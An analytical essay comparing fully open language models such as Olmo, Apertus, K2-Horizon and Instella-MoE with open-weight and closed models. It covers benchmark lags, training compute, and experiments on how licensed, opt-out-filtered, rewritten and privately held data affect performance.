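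These figures probably overstate how well open-weight models perform. Many of the tests are public, so copies of the questions end up in web crawls and then in training data. Even a developer that filters them out can choose its methods by what raises the scores. The people who run private benchmarks don't publish the questions.

A 2026 analysis estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 such measurements, the analysis estimated that open-weight models were 4 to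 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On both sets of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The analysis dates each gap by when the open model caught up. This is the right choice for tracking a trend, because dating gaps by the closed model's release would leave out those that open models haven't closed yet and make recent gaps look too short.

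The private figure is probably somewhat too high, for three reasons:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret have to run open-weight models through hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host lowers the score.
- OpenAI had access to some problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models cross its thresholds early.
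- Private benchmarks differ from public ones in subject as well as secrecy. All three benchmarks in the analysis' reasoning category are private, and reasoning is where open-weight models do worst.

None of these seems large enough to explain a gap almost twice as long, so some of the difference is probably real. Open-weight models seem to lag the frontier by four to nine months, and fully open models are further behind.

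### The fully open releases

Fully open models have grown enormously since 2022, mostly in the amount of text that developers train them on.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | about 0.35 trillion |
| Pythia | April 2023 | up to 12 billion | 0.3 trillion |
| OLMo | February 2024 | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | 32 billion | up to 6 trillion |
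| Apertus 1.0 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion |
| Olmo 3 32B, then 3.1 | November and December 2025 | 32 billion | about 5.5 trillion |
| K2-V2, then K2 Think V2 | December 2025 and January 2026 | 70 billion | — |
| K2-Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 375 billion, 23 billion active | 17 trillion |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | October 2026 | 70 billion | 17 trillion |
| Instella-MoE | 2026 | 16 billion, 2.8 billion active | 7.1 trillion |

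BLOOM came from BigScience, an international collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated. It was about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was two years old when BLOOM was released. EleutherAI built Pythia to study how models learn and wasn't trying to compete. OLMo is probably the first model in the table whose developers seriously tried to match open-weight models of the same size.

The table lists "active" parameters for two models because they are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many small subnetworks but uses only a few for each token, so it can store a lot of information while needing much less computing per token than its total size suggests. Most leading open-weight models work this way. The active parameter count is the relevant one for comparing how much computing models need.

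Developers' own reports all claim that their models compete with open-weight ones. It is more informative to look at which open-weight models they chose:

- *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2 as competitive with Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which Alibaba, Google and Meta had released between June and September 2024.
- Ai2 described the Olmo 3 base models in November 2025 as competitive with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. By then Qwen 2.5 was 14 months old.
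- *K2-V2* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, reports that the model beats Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Qwen3-235B. Those came out 15 and 8 months earlier.

By their developers' account, these models were roughly 5 to 15 months behind open-weight models. This is a favourable estimate, because developers pick comparisons that make their models look good.

The institute's next release broke the pattern. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. It compares the largest with four models from around the same time, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and reports that the largest ranks first or second on most coding and agent tests. On Toolathlon-Verified, which tests multi-step work with software tools, that model scored 65.3, higher than the other four and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.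 *K2-Horizon* identifies expert-level science as the model's main weakness.

The comparison with Luna is less impressive than it sounds, because Luna was some way from the frontier. In August 2026, it had the same Intelligence Index score as Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen, according to Willison. Still, K2-Horizon is the first fully open model whose developers could plausibly compare it with open-weight models released around the same time.

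The institute released the weights of its flagship, K2-Horizon, in September and said in the model card, Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints would come later. They were available by the time of the November report. The institute published the pretraining data itself, but for the later training stages it published only the programs that generate the data. People can rebuild those sets but may not get identical ones. In the lag test, K2-Horizon is about two months further behind if its release is dated to when outsiders could get the data.

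### What independent testers found

Independent scores for fully open models are scarce, and some survive only as copies on other companies' websites. Design for Online's *OLMo 2 32B* gives that model 10.6 on the Intelligence Index as of May 2026, and Design for Online's *AllenAI* gives Olmo 3 32B Think 12.1. Another copy, *ai2 Models*, has Olmo 3.1 32B Think at 13.9. If these are on the same version as Artificial Analysis' own figures from that spring, which seems likely from the dates and the tests involved, the best models of each kind lined up like this:

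| Kind of model | Model | Intelligence Index, April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | GPT-5.5 | 60 |
| Open-weight | Kimi K2.6 | 54 |
| Mostly open | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 |
| Fully open | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 14 |

K2 Think V2 may have belonged in the last row instead. Its only score is from a different version of the index, where Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* lists it at 11 and the median for open-weight models of similar size at 8.

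The scores in the first three rows are six points apart, and the last row is 34 points above the one before it. Much of that gap comes from size, since Nemotron 3 Ultra has 17 times as many parameters as Olmo. But size doesn't explain all of it, because Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which is almost exactly Olmo's size and came out less than four months after Olmo 3.1, scored 39.2.

Olmo's score reflects very uneven results across individual tests. Olmo 3.1 32B Think got 77% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and 76% on MMLU-Pro, which covers university subjects. It got 0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model works through tasks in a computer's command line. It also got 0% on a simulated customer-service test and on a test of reasoning over long documents.

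Those zeros probably overstate how far behind the model was. A model that never learned the format for calling tools fails every task, however well it reasons, and Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1 Think mainly on mathematics, code and instruction following. But frontier developers had shifted their focus to agents by then, while Olmo 3.1 Think was good at the kinds of tests used the year before. The team behind K2-Horizon learned from this and added examples of agents at work to the training data well before post-training.

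Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index around this kind of work. According to its current description, version 5.0.1 consists of nine tests, including office work, software automation, command-line tasks and research-level physics. Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2* shows no score for that model, and the company's pages for Olmo 3.1 32B Think and K2 Think V2 show none either. None of the three has a public API, which the company would need to test them in its usual way. The current index therefore gives little information about how fully open models perform.

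K2-Horizon 375B is the main exception. Artificial Analysis gives it 31 on one version of the index, well above the median of 18 for large open-weight models. In the company's comparison of open-weight models, which appears to use a newer version, it scores 18, behind GLM-5.3 at 32, Mistral Large 4 at 26, and Qwen 3.8 27B at 20.

K2-Horizon is the first fully open model to be clearly competitive with other open-weight models on an independent index of agentic work. It scores as high as Reflection's Beam 1.0, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. But it is at least 14 points behind the best models in that comparison. Qwen 3.8, released a few weeks earlier, scores higher with a fourteenth of K2-Horizon's total parameters.

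The independent ranking is also less favourable than the institute's own. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone cheated, because the two test different things. The institute's tests focus on the skills it trained for, while the newer index includes a lot of hard science, which the institute acknowledges as a weakness in its report.

### Comparing models of the same size

Comparing models of equal size helps to separate the effect of publishing the data from that of a smaller budget.

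The best evidence comes from Xu and colleagues on the Apertus team, who ran fully open and open-weight models through the same testing software after checking that it reproduced published scores. Their own model does not do well in their tables, which makes favouritism less of a concern. The next table gives their average scores for base models, in percent. Marin is a fully open model from a project that began at Stanford.

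| Subject | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Nemotron 3.5 30B (mostly open) | Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday language understanding | 67.7 | 68.9 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 73.3 |
| Multilingual tests | 46.4 | 45.1 | 52.3 | 48.0 | 53.6 |
| Factual knowledge | 51.5 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 67.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 76.0 | 82.8 |

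Nemotron's last figure leaves out one of the harder mathematics tests, so it is a little too high.

The fully open models score within a few points of Qwen on tests of everyday language, such as picking the sensible end of a sentence. Apertus, whose data cover more than 1,000 languages, almost matches Qwen on the multilingual tests. But the best fully open model trails Qwen by 16 points on knowledge and 15 on reasoning, which are the abilities people pay for.

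Post-training doesn't close the gap. With extended reasoning switched off, Olmo 3.1 32B correctly answered 35% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, compared with 62% for Qwen3.5 27B and 72% for Gemma 4 31B. The gaps were smaller on a basic programming test, where Olmo scored 87%, Qwen 96% and Gemma 92%, and almost disappeared in following instructions.

The same tables allow a rough estimate of the lag at equal size. Apertus 1.5 70B came out 22 months after Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, which was released in December 2024, but it scored lower on 17 of 19 tests. On this evidence, Apertus is more than 22 months behind open-weight models of its size. Olmo 3.1 32B came out a year after Llama 3.3 and has less than half the parameters, but it scored higher than Llama on 6 of the 19 tests, including both advanced mathematics tests. Olmo's lag seems to be about a year.

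#### Correcting for training compute

Models of equal size can still differ in training compute. The usual approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining is

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

At six operations per parameter per token, training Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1 × 10²⁴ operations. Qwen3 32B was trained on roughly six times as many tokens and took about 6 × 10²⁴. Ai2 says only that Olmo 3 Think was "narrowing the gap" to Qwen3 32B on its reasoning tests, so Olmo was still behind. That is a respectable result with a sixth of the compute, and the shortfall may have nothing to do with open data.

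Apertus's results are harder to excuse, because its team used about as much pretraining compute as the leading Chinese companies and got a much weaker model. The same formula gives about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70B model. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-235B and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which were among the best open-weight models when they came out.

Several things could explain this. Mixtures of experts get more out of each operation than models like Apertus, which use all their parameters for every token. The Apertus team also spread its training over a very large number of languages and used only permissively licensed text from sites that hadn't opted out. Leading companies spend much more on reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out. These tables don't show how much each factor contributed, but a lack of chips for pretraining was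 not the main problem.

Differences in compute still explain much of the gap between models with fully open training data and the closed frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about nine times the figure for Apertus and more than 60 times that for Olmo, though it calls the estimate speculative.

K2-Horizon's 375B flagship took only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than half as many as Kimi K2.5. The institute's own 32B model, which uses all its parameters for every token and trained on 22 trillion tokens, took about 4 × 10²⁴. *K2-Horizon* also reports that a 36B mixture of experts with a seventh of the active parameters came within a few points of that 32B model on every benchmark after training on the same data. Copying the architecture of the leading open-weight models seems like an easy place to start improving fully open models on a fixed budget.

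#### Small models

The gap is smallest among models that run on a laptop or a single graphics card. Apertus 1.5 8B beat Qwen3.5 9B by 1 to 4 points on all three of Xu and colleagues' instruction-following tests, but scored 13 points lower on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

The strongest claim is for AMD's Instella-MoE. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* gives the final model an average score of 73.2 on twelve tests, compared with 72.0 for Ai2's Olmo 3 7B Think, 70.5 for Google's Gemma 4 E4B and 69.7 for Qwen3.5 4B. If these results hold, a fully open model would have beaten open-weight models of similar or larger active size.

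The lead over Qwen comes almost entirely from two editions of the AIME mathematics competition, where Instella-MoE scored 77% and 73% and Qwen scored 58% and 52%. Without those two tests, the averages are 72.8 and 72.6. Qwen is also clearly ahead on graduate science and broad knowledge. I would call the overall result a draw with a Qwen model that had already been out for some months.

Instella-MoE's developers took their pretraining text from collections that other people had published, including several from Nvidia and one from the Abu Dhabi institute, and used Ai2's data for most of the later training stages. Their model beat Ai2's 7B model with less than half the active parameters. Open-source software depends on people building on each other's work in this way, and it seems to be working here, at least at a scale where one company can afford to repeat the training.

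### Problems with the scores

Small differences in how people run a test can matter more than the differences between models. On IFBench, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, Xu and colleagues measured 23% for Olmo 3.1 32B Think, while *ai2 Models* gives a figure of 66%, copied from Artificial Analysis. On AIME 2025, the two sources nearly agree, at 79% and 77%. Software can easily check a mathematics answer because it is a single number, but a score for following instructions may depend on whether the check includes the model's reasoning, how long the answer may be, and how strictly the check treats partial success.

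Some of the fully open models' worst results are probably errors of this kind. In the Apertus tables, K2-V2 gets 88% on MMLU, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B, but only 31% on a test of following simple instructions, where every other model gets at least 65%. It's hard to believe the model is that bad at following instructions. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that short output limits and failures to extract the answer can lower the scores of models that reason at length.

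Developers also tune to the tests they watch. The Apertus team kept six tests out of its development process and published results for those six and for the tests it did use. Between the first and last stages of post-training, the 70B model's average rose by 9.0 points on the tests used in development and by 3.2 on the other six. The gains differ partly because the first set includes chat and safety tests, where the later stages were meant to improve performance. Still, the gap is roughly what one would expect from tuning in a project that was trying to avoid it. Other developers rarely publish such a comparison, so it's unclear how much their scores would drop on tests they hadn't used.

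Scores are a weak guide to how useful a model is for a particular job. An experienced programmer who wants to read and understand every change may be happy with a model a year behind the frontier, since they would check its work anyway, while someone who wants to hand over a whole project needs the best model available. The programmer needs to know whether a fully open model is good enough, which an index that ranks models against each other doesn't show.

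### Applying the three tests

Fully open models clearly fail the same-date test. The best of them, K2-Horizon, is well behind the leading open-weight models, which are behind the closed frontier. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which estimates general ability from all of its tests. Its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists index scores for twelve open-weight models, from 341 for Kimi K3.1 Pro down to 318, and K2-Horizon isn't among them.

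Open-weight models come closer to meeting the lag test. They trail the closed frontier by some four to nine months, and that lag has grown only slowly. Fully open models don't have a stable lag. Olmo 3.1 was about a year behind open-weight models and Apertus 1.5 more than 22 months, while K2-Horizon may be only a few months behind on the tests that suit it. Each model's distance from the closed frontier is its lag behind open-weight models plus the open-weight lag.

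Lags are also at their smallest on release day. Three leading open-weight models came out within about a week in April 2026, while Ai2 took eight months to go from OLMo 2 32B to Olmo 3 and fell further behind throughout that time. With so few developers, the lag of fully open models depends heavily on whether one or two institutions have released a model recently. It would have looked very different in August 2026, before K2-Horizon.

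Fully open models do best in the like-for-like comparison, but their results depend on size. Below about 10 billion active parameters, they are roughly level with open-weight models in mathematics and instruction following and behind in knowledge. Around 30 billion, Olmo is about a year behind, though it was trained on a sixth as many tokens. At 70 billion, Apertus is far behind despite plenty of compute. These results don't establish that publishing the data is a greater handicap for larger models, because each comparison involves a different team with different data rules and methods, and those differences could easily explain the pattern.

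## Experiments on what publishable data costs in performance

Controlled experiments separate the effect of the data from the effects of the team, the budget and the training method. Researchers train the same model several times with the same code, settings and number of tokens, changing only the data, and compare the scores.

Almost all the data in these experiments is public, because closed developers don't share theirs. The experiments therefore measure how much performance a developer loses by following stricter rules about public data, but they can't measure how much it loses by not having OpenAI's private data. Estimating that loss requires more indirect evidence.

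### Leaving out websites that opt out

Most large websites have a robots.txt file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Since mid-2023 many have used it to block AI companies' crawlers, but older crawls still contain their pages. *Apertus* (2025) applied each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 to all its crawls back to 2013, deleting the blocked pages and keeping pages from sites that had no such file.

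In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), several of whom also work on Apertus, measured how excluding sites that block AI crawlers affects performance. They took FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers, which reduced the tokens by 8%. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% on ten standard tests, and the model trained on the filtered one averaged 42.8%.

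The tie is slightly lucky. On Winogrande, where guessing gets 50%, the second model scored five points higher than the first, but neither got above 58%. Without that test, the second model is 0.3 points behind, which is still well within the noise.

They also removed 1,158 news publishers from the permitted data, another 4% of the tokens. The average barely moved, to 42.6%, probably because other sites republish the news. After the opt-out filter, 0.27% of the remaining documents still shared a 50-word passage with a New York Times page, down from 0.35%.

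Medicine was the exception. The group continued training a compliant model and added back the opted-out sites from one field at a time. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the medical sites raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding back news sites, or maths and science sites, made no consistent difference. The medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science, so part of the difference may be due to the amount of data rather than its subject.

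On these numbers, respecting opt-outs explains little of why Apertus trails open-weight models of its size. The effect could be larger if many more sites opt out.

### Using only openly licensed text

Most sites don't block crawlers, so a corpus that respects opt-outs is still mostly copyrighted text whose authors never gave permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Its eight terabytes come from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, openly licensed code, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

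In a controlled test, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on their openly licensed text scored higher on every test than those trained on the three earlier collections of such text. It also beat the model trained on FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus from Hugging Face, on MMLU and school science questions. The FineWeb model did better on most of the other tests, by a wide margin on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the openly licensed data has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, which people rarely publish under a Creative Commons licence.

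They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 and 2 trillion tokens. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and token budget, such as Meta's Llama 1, on more than half the tests and did especially well on code. This comparison is less controlled than the previous one, since different teams trained those models, and they were up to two years old. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests.

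The main problem is the limited supply of openly licensed text. Eight terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, and some of the largest sources, such as patents, are poor training text. For the 2-trillion-token run, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. A developer that wanted 15 trillion tokens, as the Apertus team did, could not get them from this supply.

One response is to have models write the missing text. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built *MixtureVitae*, a 211-billion-token dataset that combines permissively licensed text with government websites and a large amount of synthetic maths, code and instruction data. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of each dataset they compared.

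| Training data | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Short Python programs (MBPP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MixtureVitae | 53% | 38% |
| Comma dataset | 6% | 22% |
| DCLM, a filtered web corpus | 2% | 1% |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ, Nvidia's filtered and rephrased web corpus | 3% | 0% |

On ten general tests, MixtureVitae beat every other permissive dataset, overtook FineWeb-Edu and came close to DCLM, although Nvidia's corpus did best. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the instruction and maths data in a smaller run, the school maths score fell from 47% to 3%. Removing the web text lowered it only to 41%.

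The maths gain is less general than it looks, because the dataset includes GSM8K's practice problems and many synthetic problems in the same style. The score held up when the team removed the test questions that overlapped with the training data, but a model that has seen thousands of similar problems will still do far better on this test than on maths generally.

Kandpal and colleagues chose to leave out all text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether people may put an open licence on text from a model trained on unlicensed text. Nguyen and colleagues accepted model-written text if the model had a permissive licence. Much of the difference between 6% and 53% comes from these different choices.

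### Selecting and rewriting web text

Developers can gain much more from choosing web pages well than they lose by respecting opt-outs. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up the standard experiment in *DataComp-LM*. They published a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, with a fixed training recipe at five scales, so that anyone could test a way of filtering the pool. In their own 416 training runs, the most useful filter was a small classifier trained to recognize good pages. Models with 7 billion parameters scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, depending on the details of that classifier.

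A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline, the best DCLM dataset, scored 64% on MMLU after 2.6 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. So in 2024, a model trained on a public dataset could nearly match a leading open-weight model of about the same size. FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, also came out that year. Later corpora such as Nvidia's Nemotron-CC built on DCLM.

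By then the supply of usable web text was no longer growing quickly, and the next step was to rewrite it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used small models to turn web pages into maths problems, question-and-answer lists, tables or tutorials. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on half rewritten and half original text and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Training on DCLM gave an average of 13.8, and the four rewriting styles gave 14.3 to 15.3. All the scores are low because the models were tiny and barely trained.

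A bigger rewriting model didn't help. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters produced better training data than the 27-billion version, 15.3 against 14.8. This suggests that the gain comes from the format rather than the rewriting model's knowledge, and that fully open developers don't need a frontier model for the job. The best result, 15.9, came from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face that is itself fully open. The team used it to produce 486 billion tokens and published them.

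### Training on data that owners keep

Some owners of good data would let others benefit from it but won't hand it over. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a way to include such data, which works as follows:

1. Ai2 trains an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on public data and gives each owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second set of subnetworks, called an expert, freezes everything else, and trains the expert on its own data.
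3. The owner sends back the expert, plus a list of numbers that summarizes what its data is about. A router later uses these numbers to decide which experts handle each token.
4. Ai2 joins the experts into one mixture-of-experts model. Anyone can remove a data owner's contribution later by deleting its expert.

To test this, the team kept seven kinds of data out of the public model's training: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined model, a gain of 24%, although the paper's headline figure is 41%. About half of the gain came from maths and code, which the public model could hardly do.

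The fairest measure of how much performance is lost by training on the datasets separately comes from a smaller version with three private datasets. The public model scored 36.9, the combined model 47.8, and a model trained on all the data together, with twice the compute, 51.5. So the owners could keep their data and still provide about three-quarters of the improvement that came from training on all the data together.

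Data that stays with its owner can still leak through the model. When the researchers gave the combined model the first 32 tokens of documents from its maths data, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost word for word. *MetaMoE* (2026) notes that the routing numbers also leak information, because they start as an average over the private documents and reveal that average. *FlexMoRE* (2026) makes the combined model smaller by replacing some full-size experts with much smaller ones.

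All seven of FlexOlmo's "private" datasets were public or had once been public, so nobody yet knows how much real hospital or company records would add. A model trained with such records also wouldn't be fully open, because outsiders could inspect the base model's data but not the owners'. That is closer to what Nvidia does with Nemotron. FlexOlmo offers a way to improve a mostly open model while keeping the part that outsiders can't check clearly separate.

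### Whether small-model results carry over

All these experiments are small. The table uses the same approximation as before, six operations per active parameter per token. For FlexOlmo, it includes the training tokens for both the public model and the experts.

| Experiment | Largest model | Training tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kandpal and colleagues, dataset comparison | 1.7 billion | 28 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ |
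| Niklaus and colleagues | 6.2 billion | 21 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Fan and colleagues, trained from scratch | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Li and colleagues, fixed recipe | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1 × 10²² |
| Fan and colleagues, sites added back | 1.5 billion | 1.7 trillion | 2 × 10²² |
| Shi and colleagues | 7 billion, before merging | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²² |

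Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is about a thousand times the largest of these and 200,000 times the smallest.

There is decent evidence that datasets rank similarly at different model sizes within this range. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several model sizes. Results at 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those at 7 billion, rising to 0.96 at 1.4 billion and 0.98 at 2.8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues also found that a 1-billion-parameter rewriting model was big enough whether the model they trained had 500 million parameters or 6.2 billion.

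Rankings can still change as training gets longer. In the MixtureVitae experiment, that dataset led on MMLU until about 260 billion tokens, when Nvidia's corpus overtook it, plausibly because MixtureVitae has only 211 billion tokens and the model had started to repeat them. Data supply is a general problem for applying these results to the frontier. If an experiment uses 100 billion tokens from a collection of more than a trillion, removing 8% of the collection doesn't hurt performance, because plenty of text remains. A developer that needs 20 trillion tokens and already uses all the good text available has to replace what it removes with worse text or more repetition.

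Small models also can't remember much, so experiments on them can't show the loss of rare facts. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles, on which guessing gets 25%. Their model trained with the opted-out sites got 28.9%, the one trained without them got 27.5%, and GPT-4o got 89.8%. Some of GPT-4o's score is probably good guessing, but the group's two models knew almost none of these facts, so they had few to lose. The medical gap fits this too, since it was clear after 1.7 trillion tokens of training and hardly visible after 100 billion. However, the gap on their broader set of factual questions shrank with longer training.

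The experiments are good evidence about which filters and formats work, but much weaker evidence that a frontier model would lose nothing from the same restrictions. They are most likely to miss a loss of factual knowledge. The best fully open base models also trail Qwen by 16 points on knowledge, though the experiments can't show how much of that gap comes from data rules.

### Which kinds of data have an open substitute

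The experiments treat some kinds of data much better than others.

| Kind of data | Best open substitute | How good it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General web text | Filtered and rewritten Common Crawl | Good |
| News | Copies and summaries on other sites | Good for general tests, weaker for specific facts |
| Code | Openly licensed repositories | Good for public code |
| Maths | Web pages, plus synthetic problems | Good at the level these experiments test |
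| Books | Old books and open textbooks | Partial |
| Specialist knowledge | Open-access papers | Partial, with a measurable gap in medicine |
| Example answers and preferences | Text from other models | Good, but it depends on those models |
| Records of product use | Small collections of donated chats | Poor |
| Paid expert demonstrations | Volunteers' and models' answers | Poor for hard professional work |
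| Reinforcement learning environments | Published and automatically built ones | Partial and improving |

Books are the hardest pretraining source to judge. Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that many early models used, disappeared from the internet after complaints of infringement. *Stacked from One* (2026), a paper on extending models to long documents, reports that models trained without Books3 are worse at predicting text. It attributes this to professional writers producing long, well-organized text with little noise. That sounds plausible, but the comparison doesn't show whether other good long documents would work as well.

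There are plenty of old books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) released 242 billion tokens of public-domain books from Harvard's library, which is under 2% of what the Apertus team used. Public-domain books in the United States mostly predate 1929, so they can teach a model to follow a long argument but not modern medicine. Open textbooks supply some of that newer knowledge. Other newer books exist in digital form, but permission to use them for research doesn't include permission to publish them. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Norway's national library has digitized almost every book in Norwegian, and that researchers trained models on copyrighted ones with the rights holders' consent, which didn't allow them to simply post the books online.

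Even a small licensed source can keep a model's training data from being fully open. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, whose developers built most of its pretraining data from Nvidia's public datasets and published the full list of sources and proportions. But they can't publish Genios, a corpus they bought that makes up 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of training.

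### The data with the weakest substitutes

Public experiments barely cover the data that companies now compete over, because it is mostly post-training data and the companies keep it private. Substitutes for the three main kinds are weak for different reasons.

Records of product use show a developer what people ask for and where its model fails. For a coding assistant, they can also show whether the user kept the code. Privacy prevents anyone from publishing these records in bulk. A fully open developer also can't collect many because few people use its models, which is partly why those models improve slowly. The best public substitutes are collections of chats that people agreed to share. Ai2's WildChat, for example, gathered a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT. These are useful for learning what people ask, but they show the behavior of another company's model from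 a few years ago.

Expert demonstrations, such as a doctor's careful answer or a programmer's record of solving a hard problem, are easier to publish because the developer usually owns what it paid for. But they are expensive, and publishing them gives them to competitors for free. They are therefore the most obvious kind of data for a government or charity to buy for everyone. Models can now write good answers to many questions themselves, so paid experts matter most where the best models still fail, and an open developer has no model to copy from in those areas.

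Reinforcement learning environments are somewhere in between. A vendor that sells the same environment to several labs has a reason to forbid publication. But developers can automatically build coding environments from openly licensed projects that come with tests, and Nvidia released environments with Nemotron 3 Ultra. Simulated versions of office software or a company's internal systems are harder to build, and an environment is only as useful as its grader, which takes skilled work to get right.

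Maths ability nearly vanished in the MixtureVitae run without instruction data, which is the closest thing to a controlled test of this kind of data. The test covered only simple problems and tiny models, but it suggests that a modest amount of the right task data can matter more than a lot of extra web text.

### Are open post-training recipes falling further behind?

Lambert left Ai2 in 2026 and wrote that June, in *Farewell Ai2* on Interconnects, that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and losing ground. He cited how quickly other labs were improving through new methods such as on-policy distillation and agentic workflows, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

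His account of Ai2 and the model's scores both support his view. He wrote that the team was too slow to react to reasoning models in 2025 and that he never got a large post-training project going after Olmo 3. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 0% on several agent tests on which open-weight models were already competing.

The best evidence against him is Instella-MoE, which came out after he wrote and used one of the two methods he named, on-policy distillation. In this method, the small model writes its own answer, and at each step a stronger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then moves the small model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The advantage over copying finished answers is that this corrects the mistakes the small model actually makes. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, AMD's team used several teachers in its last stage, and the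 recipe is public like the rest of the model.

The Apertus team has also become more open about this stage. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues published the mixture of example conversations, a pool of scored answers and the preference pairs they made from them. Switching on the new thinking mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model's maths scores by up to 20 points.

Lambert was probably right in June but is somewhat less so now, because fully open developers have caught up on some of the methods, at least for small models. Instella-MoE was tested on maths, code, chat and instruction following, but not on long tasks with tools, where Lambert thought the labs were gaining fastest. K2-Horizon does well on those tasks for a fully open model, but it still trails the best open-weight models, and its post-training data is public only as programs that generate it. The methods seem to spread within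 months, but the environments and user feedback don't spread in the same way.

### Distillation, and whether the result is fully open

Distillation is the main reason the gap isn't larger. An open developer that can't afford thousands of experts to write answers can use a strong model to generate them. Much of the instruction data in MixtureVitae came from other models, and the Apertus team scored answers from a pool of models to make its preference data. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Closed developers generally don't offer these probabilities through their products, so in practice the teachers are open-weight models.

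A model trained on a closed model's outputs can be fully open in the usual sense if its developer publishes those outputs, because anyone can then read the training data and repeat the run. But nobody outside the company that owns the closed model knows what that model was trained on, or can explain why it gave a strange answer that the new model then copied. If the company retires the closed model, nobody can extend the dataset with it either.

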